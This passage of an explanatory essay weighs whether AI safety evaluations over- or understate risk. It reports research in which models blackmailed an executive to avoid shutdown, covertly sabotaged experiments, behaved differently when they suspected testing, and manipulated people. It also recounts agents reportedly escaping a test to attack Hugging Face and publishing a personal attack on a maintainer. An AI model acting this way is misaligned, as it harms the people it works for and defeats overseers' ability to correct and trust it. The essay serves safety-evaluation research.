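| Urgent deadline, gpt-oss-120B | at most 16% | 91% |

The two Milgram results fall well within the range of the others, so there is no sign here that the famous setting generally makes models look more dangerous. The comparison is crude because the rows use different models, tasks and pressures. Neither Milgram version includes a condition without an experimenter giving orders, so it is unclear how much of either rate is due to authority.

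gpt-oss-120B and Kimi-K2.5 took part in both the shock experiment and the purchasing test, which allows a closer comparison. gpt-oss-120B gave the final shock in one of 30 trials in the closest condition but chose an uncertified vendor in 91% of trials with a deadline. Kimi never gave the final shock, yet it chose an uncertified vendor every time. (Okamoto and colleagues had turned off Kimi's reasoning mode, which may have affected its choices.) Someone who knew only the Milgram results would have expected both models to resist pressure at work.

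The most likely reason is that buying the wrong toner is much less serious than shocking a man who has stopped responding. A fair test of the setting's effect would keep the harm the same. For example, the model could control a patient's painkiller pump while a doctor orders twelve increases in the dose. The patient's reactions would match Bob's, and the doctor would use the same five prods. If a model gave the final shock in 20 of 30 trials but the final dose in only 5, the shock test would overstate the danger, at least in that kind of work, whereas 25 final doses would mean the test understated it.

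## Whether red-team results from recognisable scenarios mislead

The best-known red-team test of recent years raises the same problem as the Milgram versions, although it isn't based on a psychology experiment. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI agent that handles a fictional company's email. Alex reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will shut Alex down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs and GPT-4.1 in 80. Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, meaning that an agent deliberately harms the organisation it works for to avoid replacement or pursue a goal.

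Machines that fight their own shutdown are common in fiction. Sceptics think the 96% mainly shows how strongly the scenario prompts a model to act out that story, while defenders think a model's readiness to do so is itself a danger.

### The sceptics' case

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Herb Terrace, who ran one of those projects, reviewed hours of video and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the chimp Nim to make the right signs. The researchers think that elaborate scenarios can prompt models in a similar way. The blackmail scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think it shows that models can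 behave unethically but is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

Some researchers compare a model to an actor convincingly playing a gangster. If the character attacks a rival on stage, we learn nothing about how the actor behaves at home. On this view, a model that behaves harmfully in a recognisable red-team scenario may be playing the role the scenario suggests, so the result may not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

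They also argue that a sinister cover story can make ordinary confusion look like malice. In some tests, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, but nobody would find that alarming. Researchers could run both versions and see whether the shutdown scenario produces any behaviour that the dessert scenario doesn't.

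### The defenders' case

Anthropic's claims about its blackmail tests are more modest than the headlines about them. In 2025 it reported no evidence of agentic misalignment in real deployments and didn't expect such scenarios to be common. It ran the tests to look for harmful behaviour before it caused harm. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and when Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 37%.

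A defender of these red-team results can accept that the model was continuing a familiar story, because developers want an assistant that doesn't blackmail people even when a situation reads like a thriller. Real inboxes sometimes read that way, for instance when a scammer has written some of the emails. The comparison with an actor also has a weakness here because, unlike an actor firing blanks, an agent with a working email account sends a real threat even if it is playing a part.

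Summerfield and colleagues reply that a model that misbehaves only when its instructions lead it there is much less worrying than one with harmful goals of its own, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This reply does not easily explain why Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of the runs that included a direct instruction against it.

Anthropic also ran a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, and no model blackmailed anyone. The threat or the conflict must therefore have caused the blackmail, but the control doesn't show whether it did so by giving the model a motive or by completing a recognisable plot. Anthropic mentions a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model may have been inclined to use everything it was given because the prompt put the affair and the shutdown side by side. Burying the affair among thousands of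 dull emails would be a good test.

### Three claims a test can support

A red-team result may support the claim that a behaviour can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one model is worse than another. Exaggeration only slightly weakens the claim that a behaviour can happen, but it greatly weakens a claim about its rate, and its effect on a comparison between models is unpredictable.

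If a test is meant to show only that a model can behave in a certain way, it hardly matters whether the true rate in the scenario is 96% or 9%. But the behaviour has to recur, since a single bad output may be a fluke. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, which could be a mistake if it happens once but suggests cheating if it keeps happening. The claim also extends only to the conditions that the tester staged. If a model obeys only when the prompt mentions Milgram, the test doesn't show that it can obey without that cue.

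Even apart from exaggeration, the 96% is a poor estimate of how often models behave harmfully in actual use, because it largely reflects how well the researchers searched for prompts that produced harm. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. An account quoted in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* says they had to add details, such as an unreachable chief executive and failed attempts to persuade Kyle, until harm seemed the only option left.

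A ranking would survive if the scenario exaggerated every model's misconduct by the same factor. Anthropic's results for four of the models suggest that it doesn't:

| Model | Blackmail, with threat of replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking secret documents, with conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
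| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

Qwen looks much safer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first column and far more dangerous in the last. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so differences this large can't be due to chance. The models may really differ in what triggers harmful behaviour, or the scenarios may suit some models better than others. In either case, a buyer can't judge from a single scenario which model is safer.

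Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, warn against using their newer tests to rank models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. They add that a model's low rate may just mean they hadn't found a version of the scenario that would elicit the behaviour.

In one of their scenarios, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. The 95% interval for Gemini is roughly 34% to 74%, while a model with no cases in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to about 16%. Gemini stands out in this scenario, but 20 runs per model are too few to rank the others. The researchers developed the scenario largely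 on Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5. This probably doesn't fully explain Gemini's high rate, because Claude Opus 4.5 never covertly sabotaged the work.

### Recognition can push the rate either way

When Bose named Asch's study, gpt-oss-120B conformed far more. But recognition need not always make a model look worse, because recognising a famous story is different from recognising a safety test. Researchers call the latter evaluation awareness, meaning a model's belief, stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. A model that identifies Milgram's experiment might continue the story and press the last switch, or it might infer that someone is checking its safety and refuse.

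Anthropic's blackmail study includes the most cited evidence that evaluation awareness reduces misconduct. In 500 further runs, Anthropic prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not reported |

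If the model behaves in real use as it did in the runs it called real, a test that it recognises as a test will understate the danger. However, the researchers did not control which runs the model called real. In some runs, it may already have been reasoning towards blackmail and called the scenario real as part of its justification. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

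Asking the question seems to have changed the behaviour too. The first two rows amount to about 80 cases of blackmail, so the overall rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on how many of the runs without a conclusion involved blackmail. Without the question, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% or 96% of runs, depending on whether it also had a conflicting goal. Even the 55.1% rate is well below both figures. Asking a model to consider its situation may make it more careful, whatever it concludes.

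Other models also carried out requests less often when they showed awareness of a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B carried out the request in 16% of the cases where it showed this awareness and 39% of the others. The figures were 15% and 46% for Qwen3-32B, and 30% and 43% for a third model. The comparison has similar problems, because the aware cases included more hypothetical scenarios, so the two groups of prompts were not alike.

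Experiments that change a model's internal activity avoid that problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which researchers suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is better evidence of cause and effect, although the same patterns might also make a model wary of real scams, so suppressing them could do harm by removing that wariness.

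Some findings don't fit the idea that awareness makes models behave better:

- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the kind of test a model thinks it is in matters, and that reasoning about a test of its capabilities predicts compliance. A model that takes a dangerous request for an exam question may therefore look worse than it would in use.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.
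- Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, more than any other model. It sabotaged the work covertly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to show a difference in either direction.

Reading transcripts for remarks about testing doesn't solve the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones at better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was a poor guide to which answers did. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that most open models almost never mentioned a test in agentic misalignment scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds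 only a weak connection between detecting a test and acting differently in it, so awareness doesn't necessarily change behaviour.

Most safety tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model can recognise a test when asked without having considered the possibility unprompted, so these figures don't show how often GPT-5.2 suspected a test. But in alignment tests, 62 to 76% of its runs included reasoning about oversight or scoring, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

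Models can also be ranked wrongly for safety if some recognise tests more often than others. Suppose two models would each do harm in 10% of the cases they take for real and 2% of those they recognise as tests. If one recognises 80% of the tests and the other 10%, their measured rates of harm are 3.6% and 9.2%. The first model appears more than twice as safe, although the two would behave identically in use. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because it so often mentioned being tested.

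### Training on stories about AI

If models misbehave in tests because they were trained on text about misbehaving AI, changing that text should change the results. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different text. They removed most discussion of AI from one version's training text. For two others, they kept it and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving harmfully (for one version) or responsibly (for the other). They then gave each version thousands of short scenarios with a choice between a harmful and a responsible action. The scenarios came in two sets, and the added documents described situations like those in only one of them.

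| Training text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about responsible AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affects how a model answers such questions. The documents about harmful AI raised the rate only on questions that resembled those documents, as one would expect if the model had learned what an AI does in those particular scenes. Removing text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, so the model also seems to learn something more general from ordinary text about AI.

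All the versions then received the same further training to turn them into assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about responsible AI. The version trained on extra documents about harmful AI did slightly better than the ordinary one, so more bad examples in the training text don't always produce a worse assistant.

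This experiment supports the defenders as much as the sceptics, who can cite it as evidence of contamination. If reading about treacherous machines makes a model act treacherously in its work, a test that reveals this is accurate, wherever the tendency came from. The test misleads only if the reading changes how the model answers dramatic questions but not how it works. Tice and colleagues measured answers to questions, so their results can't show which of these happens.

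### Evidence from real use

Staged scenarios aren't needed to show that some kinds of misconduct can happen. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour and still includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of which its compilers believe occurred in real use. In the case nearest to blackmail, which Lynch and colleagues recount, a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software rejected an AI agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Like Alex, that agent had permission to publish and someone in its way.

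OpenAI's agents have done damage on a larger scale. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they escaped the company's control in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents broke out of a test and compromised the company's infrastructure. A model's behaviour in a test can therefore harm real people, even if the model would have behaved better elsewhere.

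In another incident, agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI did not disclose the incident at first because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting such cases. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these cases.

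Published incidents can't show how often incidents happen, because companies choose which ones to publish and nobody knows how many sessions went well. Monitoring inside a company comes closer to giving a rate. AiNews reports that OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding-agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one per 10,000 runs, and none of the highest severity.

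This is not directly comparable with a 96% blackmail rate, because in most coding sessions the agent has nothing to gain by breaking a rule. If only 4,000 of 20 million runs gave it something to gain, a thousand alerts would mean that it broke the rule in a quarter of those 4,000. The account quoted by thezvi similarly attributes the absence of blackmail in use to a lack of opportunity, since agents at the time often couldn't send emails or act without a person's approval. As companies give agents more permissions, agents have more opportunities even if the models stay the same.

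### A hypothetical obedience test

Suppose a tester runs three versions of an obedience scenario 100 times each. The agent carries out the harmful order in 80% of runs when the prompt names Milgram's experiment and describes a shock generator, in 30% when it describes the generator without naming the experiment, and in 10% when it uses neither and sets a new story in a chemical plant.

The tester can report all three rates with their conditions and say that removing the name lowered compliance by 50 percentage points. The further 20-point drop is harder to interpret, because the chemical plant scenario may differ from the shock generator one in how serious the harm is or how clear the order is, as well as in how familiar it is. It would be wrong to report that "80% of AI agents obey harmful orders". It would also be wrong to claim that the test exaggerated the danger eightfold, because that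 assumes the rate in real use is 10%, and the tester hasn't measured that rate.

A rate of 10% can still be alarming. If a deployed agent receives 1,000 comparable orders, we should expect it to carry out about 100 of them. Ten harmful runs in 100 give a 95% interval of about 5.5% to 17.4%, or 55 to 174 harmful actions. The true figure could be higher because of evaluation awareness. If the agent recognised half of the chemical-plant runs as tests and always refused in those, it complied in 20% of the rest, which would mean 200 harmful actions.

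These calculations treat the orders as independent, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same orders. An average of 10% might come from an agent that refuses nine phrasings of an order and always obeys the tenth. A company whose managers use the tenth phrasing would get 1,000 harmful actions, while a company whose managers use the other nine would get none. Testers should therefore report how the rate varies between phrasings as well as the average.

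The 80% figure is also useful, because someone who wants the agent to do harm can write that it is taking part in a replication of Milgram's experiment. The version that names the experiment is therefore the realistic test for deliberate misuse, and the developer should fix the weakness it reveals.

But the developer shouldn't judge the repair by that version alone. If further training cuts the rate in the named version from 80% to 5% but leaves it at 10% in the chemical plant version, the model has probably learned little more than to refuse in Milgram's laboratory. The same doubt applies to any published test. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, which have been public since 2025, but in their own new scenarios some models still sabotaged work or helped to conceal fraud.

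### What would settle the dispute

Both sides make predictions about real use, so the best evidence would compare how often the same behaviour occurs in tests and in deployment. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison for ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with the share in real conversations after the new model's release.

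Across 60 comparisons covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For the kinds of misbehaviour that a conventional test also covered, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The conventional test, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This supports the sceptics' view that prompts selected to provoke failures, even those written by real users, are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

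The forecasts also have weaknesses. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, they were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for the model using its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method will also usually miss very rare events. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

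Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for staged scenarios with agents, but a company with good logs could. It might start with something agents do fairly often, such as getting around an access restriction. Researchers would find every session in which an agent met a restriction and count how often it got around it. They would then test the same model in a dramatic scenario about a restriction, in a plain one, and in replays of the real sessions, and repeat the process for several models.

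Sceptics should expect much more rule-breaking in the dramatic scenario than in real use, and a different ranking of the models. Defenders who think models behave better when they detect a test should expect no more rule-breaking than in real use. Each side could be right about different scenarios, and it would be useful to learn which features of a scenario determine which side is right.

Replaying the sessions realistically is difficult, because an agent's next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, with access to the original code and records. When a judge model was shown a real session and an imitated one and asked which was real, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart. OpenAI has also replayed internal sessions in which an agent misbehaved,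 to check whether new safeguards would catch the misbehaviour. The company picked those sessions because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, but they show that replaying real work is practical.

Developers will never have matched rates for the worst harms, because they can't wait for several disasters just to check a forecast. A staged test that shows the behaviour is possible may be the only warning of such a harm, and developers have to decide how to respond without knowing how often the behaviour would occur.

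## Simulated people inside safety tests

In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Kyle existed only in emails. Other safety tests use a second model to simulate a user who replies, so the result depends on how both models behave.

Anything a chatbot writes during a test is its real behaviour, including telling a lonely simulated user that her friends don't deserve her. The simulated user's replies are only predictions of what a person would do. Exaggeration therefore matters most when a test scores the user's reaction, such as whether she cancels her plans. It matters less when the test scores the chatbot's messages, although the user's replies still influence them.

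### Where simulated people appear

In an automated audit, one model invents situations, plays the user over many turns and looks for bad behaviour in a chatbot. A simulated user who escalates or gives in more readily than people do will lead the chatbot to behave badly more often, so the chatbot will look too dangerous. But a simulated user may also make the chatbot look too safe. Models can retrieve details from earlier in a conversation far better than people can, so a simulated user can point out a contradiction from forty messages earlier. If the simulated user also objects plainly, the chatbot gets more chances to correct itself than it would with a real person.

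In tests of persuasion and manipulation, the simulated person is the target. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, the model under test plays a con artist who tries to talk a simulated person into donating money. If the target donates more readily than a real person would, the model looks more dangerous than it is. But if researchers are testing a safeguard, such as a scam warning, and simulated targets respond to it more than people would, the safeguard looks more effective than it is.

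Testers can also simulate distressed or vulnerable people. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which simulated answers for a social group were closer to what outsiders expect of its members than to what members say themselves. A simulated user with depression may similarly follow a textbook description and state her hopelessness openly, while a real user might joke or change the subject. The chatbot would then look safer than it is, because the test included only users whose distress was easy to recognise.

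Researchers also simulate whole groups. *ElecTwit* (2026) uses a simulated social network to study persuasion, including echo chambers and chains of people persuading one another. The main danger here is uniformity. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) points out that simulated populations may vary less than human ones. Suppose that each of 100 people repeats a rumour once a certain number of others have done so. If that number is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99, the rumour reaches everyone. If it is 50 for all of them, nobody starts, but if 50 fake accounts post the rumour, all 100 people repeat it at once. A group that is too uniform can therefore make a manipulative model look harmless or very harmful, depending on the size of its campaign.

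### Simulated and real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users of customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 requests, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. A company that tested the agent with that simulator would have measured a failure rate of 22%, compared with 36% among people.

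The simulated customers also wrote differently. These figures are shares of the user's messages:

| | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The rates come from word lists and pattern matching, so they are rough, but the difference in short messages is too large to be an artefact. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once, while people gave them bit by bit. When unhappy, people were more likely to accuse the agent, while simulators often just tried something else.

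These differences probably make an agent look safer as well as more competent. An agent that follows the rules with a polite customer might break one for an angry, persistent customer, and a test with cooperative simulators would seldom reveal this. Simulated users' ratings of the conversation may not help either, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale.

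Neither better instructions nor special training solved the problem. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Four models trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did, apparently because they had trouble following the role. At least one sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

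*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other studies in which prompted models were too predictable and cooperative, so the pattern is fairly well supported. But the people in this comparison were also playing customers, and real customers with cancelled flights may be even angrier. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations, where many of the worst safety problems arise.

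### Simulated and real targets of manipulation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI adviser with a hidden goal could manipulate 120 people. The adviser tried to get them to hire the weaker candidate, give a coding assistant access to a whole home folder, back a risky business plan or choose an investment fund that paid its broker high fees. It succeeded 65.4% of the time, but 30.4% when a second model, called the warden, monitored the conversation and sent the person private warnings.

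The researchers then ran the same four scenarios with language models as targets. Without warnings, the simulated targets overall gave in less often than people, but the rates were close in every scenario except the one about file access. A model trained on thousands of warnings about file permissions is probably a poor stand-in for someone who has never thought about them. The close matches are also uncertain, because each human rate for one scenario, with or without the warden, comes from about 30 decisions and could be off by 17 points.

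In three of the four scenarios with the warden, the simulated targets followed its advice far more closely than people did. The simulation therefore made the manipulative adviser look less dangerous and the safeguard look more effective than they were with people. Both errors would encourage a developer to release the product. Overestimating the safeguard fits the idea that simulated participants pay too much attention to a treatment.

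Each model's decisions were also too uniform from run to run, and averaging over several models brought the results closer to people's. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend their simulation for comparing designs of the warden, not for estimating how easily people give in. (Their larger benchmark reports a success rate of 34.7% against simulated targets, but it covers 14 scenarios, so the difference from 65.4% does not measure the simulation's error.)

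### Ranking instead of measuring

If effect sizes from simulated users are unreliable, testers could use only the ranking, for example to find which of several chatbots is the most manipulative. This works if the simulation distorts every result in the same direction and still gives different chatbots different scores. The scores can become identical when simulated users all respond alike. Suppose real users give in to three chatbots 15%, 30% and 45% of the time. If every simulated user does what most people would do, none of them ever gives in, and all three chatbots score zero.

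Rankings of models also depend heavily on the test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target in the seven tests that needed one. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Among the five most capable models it was 0.00, so a developer comparing frontier models could get a very different order by choosing a different test.

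Much of the disagreement is unrelated to the simulated target. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second in four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but last or second to last in all three stable tests of manipulation, partly because it refused to take part in some of them. In a test that asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all models. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling to manipulate people rather than because it is bad at it. Excluding open refusals and empty answers raised the average agreement to only 0.34.

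Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the target with a Claude model in two tests, and the ranking of the models changed only modestly, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. This is reassuring about the choice of target model, but two simulated targets may share the same errors. The target's personality may matter more. In a test of persuading someone to eat less meat, the rankings for two simulated personalities correlated at −0.30. With 15 models, that isn't clearly different from zero, but it gives no sign that a ranking obtained with one personality holds for another.

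Ranking is more promising when it compares versions of one message or safeguard within a single test, which is closer to what GPT-4 did well in the survey experiments. Even then, Hullman and colleagues expect simulated rankings to be coarser than they look, and only human data can show how much coarser. As a check, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare all the agents, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the order stays the same.

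### Rescaling by a borrowed factor

Suppose a developer finds that its chatbot makes lonely simulated users 12 percentage points more likely to cancel a plan to see friends. Multiplying this by 0.56, the factor that best fitted GPT-4's predictions for US survey experiments, gives 6.7 points. This is a reasonable first guess if the test resembles those experiments, in which people read a short message and answered questions about it, but much less so for a different model, a long conversation or an unusual group of users.

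The right correction factor varies between models and topics. *LLMs in the Lab* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with human data and found that Gemini consistently overestimated effects, while Perplexity came closest to the human effect sizes. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) found that models hold much more predictive information about some economic variables than about others. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method for predicting the conclusions of experiments in everyday settings has limitations on complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

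The factor for converting simulated rates to real ones changes with the length of the conversation, even when the model's error stays the same at every turn. Suppose a real user has a 5% chance of giving in at each turn and a simulated one has a 10% chance. After one turn, the correct factor is 0.5. After 20 turns, 64% of real users and 88% of simulated ones have given in, so the correct factor is 0.73. Multiplying the simulated 88% by 0.56 would give 49%, which understates the harm by 15 percentage points.

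The correction can also make an estimate less accurate. In the warden study, the simulated targets gave in less often than people did, so multiplying their rate by 0.56 would have moved it further from the human rate.

A further problem for vulnerable users is that 0.56 comes from average effects in samples chosen to represent all Americans. An average shift of 6.7 points could mean 2 points for 90% of users and 49 points for the other 10%. The rescaled figure would then be correct, but it would hide the large effect on the people the test was meant to protect. Hullman and colleagues also report that models' predictions may be less accurate for older people and disadvantaged groups, so a factor that is right for the average user may be wrong for them.

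### Combining simulated answers with a human sample

A safer method is to collect some human answers from the population of interest and use the simulation only to make the estimate more precise. Hullman and colleagues explain several versions, of which the best known is prediction-powered inference. Applied to a treatment effect, it works like this:

1. Researchers randomly assign a small sample of people to the conditions and measure the effect, $H$.
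2. A model that hasn't seen those people's answers predicts them from each person's profile and condition. The predictions give a simulated effect for the same people, $S_{\text{same}}$.
3. The model makes the same predictions for many more profiles from the same population, which gives a second simulated effect, $S_{\text{new}}$.
4. The researchers use the difference between the two simulated effects to adjust the human one:

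$$\text{estimate} = H - \lambda\,(S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

The number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how much weight the simulation gets, and the researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose 400 volunteers talk to either the chatbot under test or a neutral one, and the chatbot under test raises the rate of cancelled plans by 5 points. In simulation, the effect is 14 points for these volunteers and 12 points for 20,000 new profiles. The volunteers therefore seem slightly more susceptible than the population, by 2 points in simulation. With a $\lambda$ of 0.3, the estimate becomes 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 4.4 points.

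The simulation exaggerates badly in this example, but the exaggeration mostly cancels out because it affects both simulated figures. If the model's predictions are useless, the best $\lambda$ is close to zero and the human result barely changes.

Another version subtracts the error measured on the volunteers, 14 − 5 = 9 points, from the simulated 12 points. This gives 3 points, the same as the first version with a $\lambda$ of 1. A third version estimates how the error depends on people's characteristics and corrects each simulated answer separately. Multiplying by 0.56 is a crude form of these methods, with a correction based on other people in other experiments.

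van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop such estimators specifically for randomised experiments. They show that the estimates of the average treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples, provided that the experiment meets certain design conditions. Some of their estimators tune the weight separately for each condition, and their software helps researchers to divide a budget between human answers and predictions. Unbiased means correct on average over many repetitions, so the result of any one experiment can still be well off.

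The gain in precision has been small so far. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the human sample worth at most 11,275. The arithmetic explains why. With a very large number of simulated answers, $n$ people are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people, where $r$ is the correlation between individuals' real and predicted answers within a condition. An $r$ of 0.35 makes 400 volunteers worth 456. Doubling their value would take an $r$ of 0.71, however many simulated people the researchers add. A model that gives everyone in a condition the same answer adds nothing, so variance compression limits this method too.

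*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric analysis, says simulated subjects in this approach "amplify, rather than fully replace" people. The volunteers and the simulated profiles must come from the same population. If all 400 volunteers are healthy adults, the estimate applies only to healthy adults, even if researchers add 20,000 simulated teenagers with depression.

### When testing on people would be wrong

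Researchers shouldn't test a chatbot by letting it encourage a real person's suicide, or measure how well a model lies by having it defraud real pensioners. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite the difficulty of testing such high-risk persuasion on people as one reason for automated tests. Simulated victims can't be hurt, and if a developer refuses to use them, its customers may be the first people exposed to the harmful behavior.

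The ethical case for simulation is strongest where there is the least human data to check it against. Hullman and colleagues mention a proposal to use models for riskier versions of well-known designs such as the Stanford Prison experiment. Such a simulation would have no human result to calibrate against, and the model's training data would include many accounts of the original. Even *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), which argues that models can sometimes match the accuracy of human data, lists safety-critical applications among the cases where its argument doesn't hold.

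Researchers can collect some of the missing human data ethically. After an ethics review, Wachowiak and colleagues manipulated real people over invented decisions, then explained the study to them and let them withdraw their data. Developers can also test a protection instead of a harm by giving a safer version of a chatbot to a random half of its existing users. This measures a real effect on vulnerable users without exposing anyone to more risk than before, although it can't show how a more dangerous chatbot would affect them.

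For the worst harms, testers can at least score what the chatbot writes, not how the simulated user reacts. They might report that it advised against calling a doctor in 30 of 100 simulated conversations, and ask clinicians to judge those messages. They should also vary the simulated user, because in the larger warden benchmark the manipulative adviser's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50% depending on the target's personality. If the chatbot discourages every kind of simulated user from calling a doctor, the developer has good reason to fix it even without knowing how many real people would take the advice.
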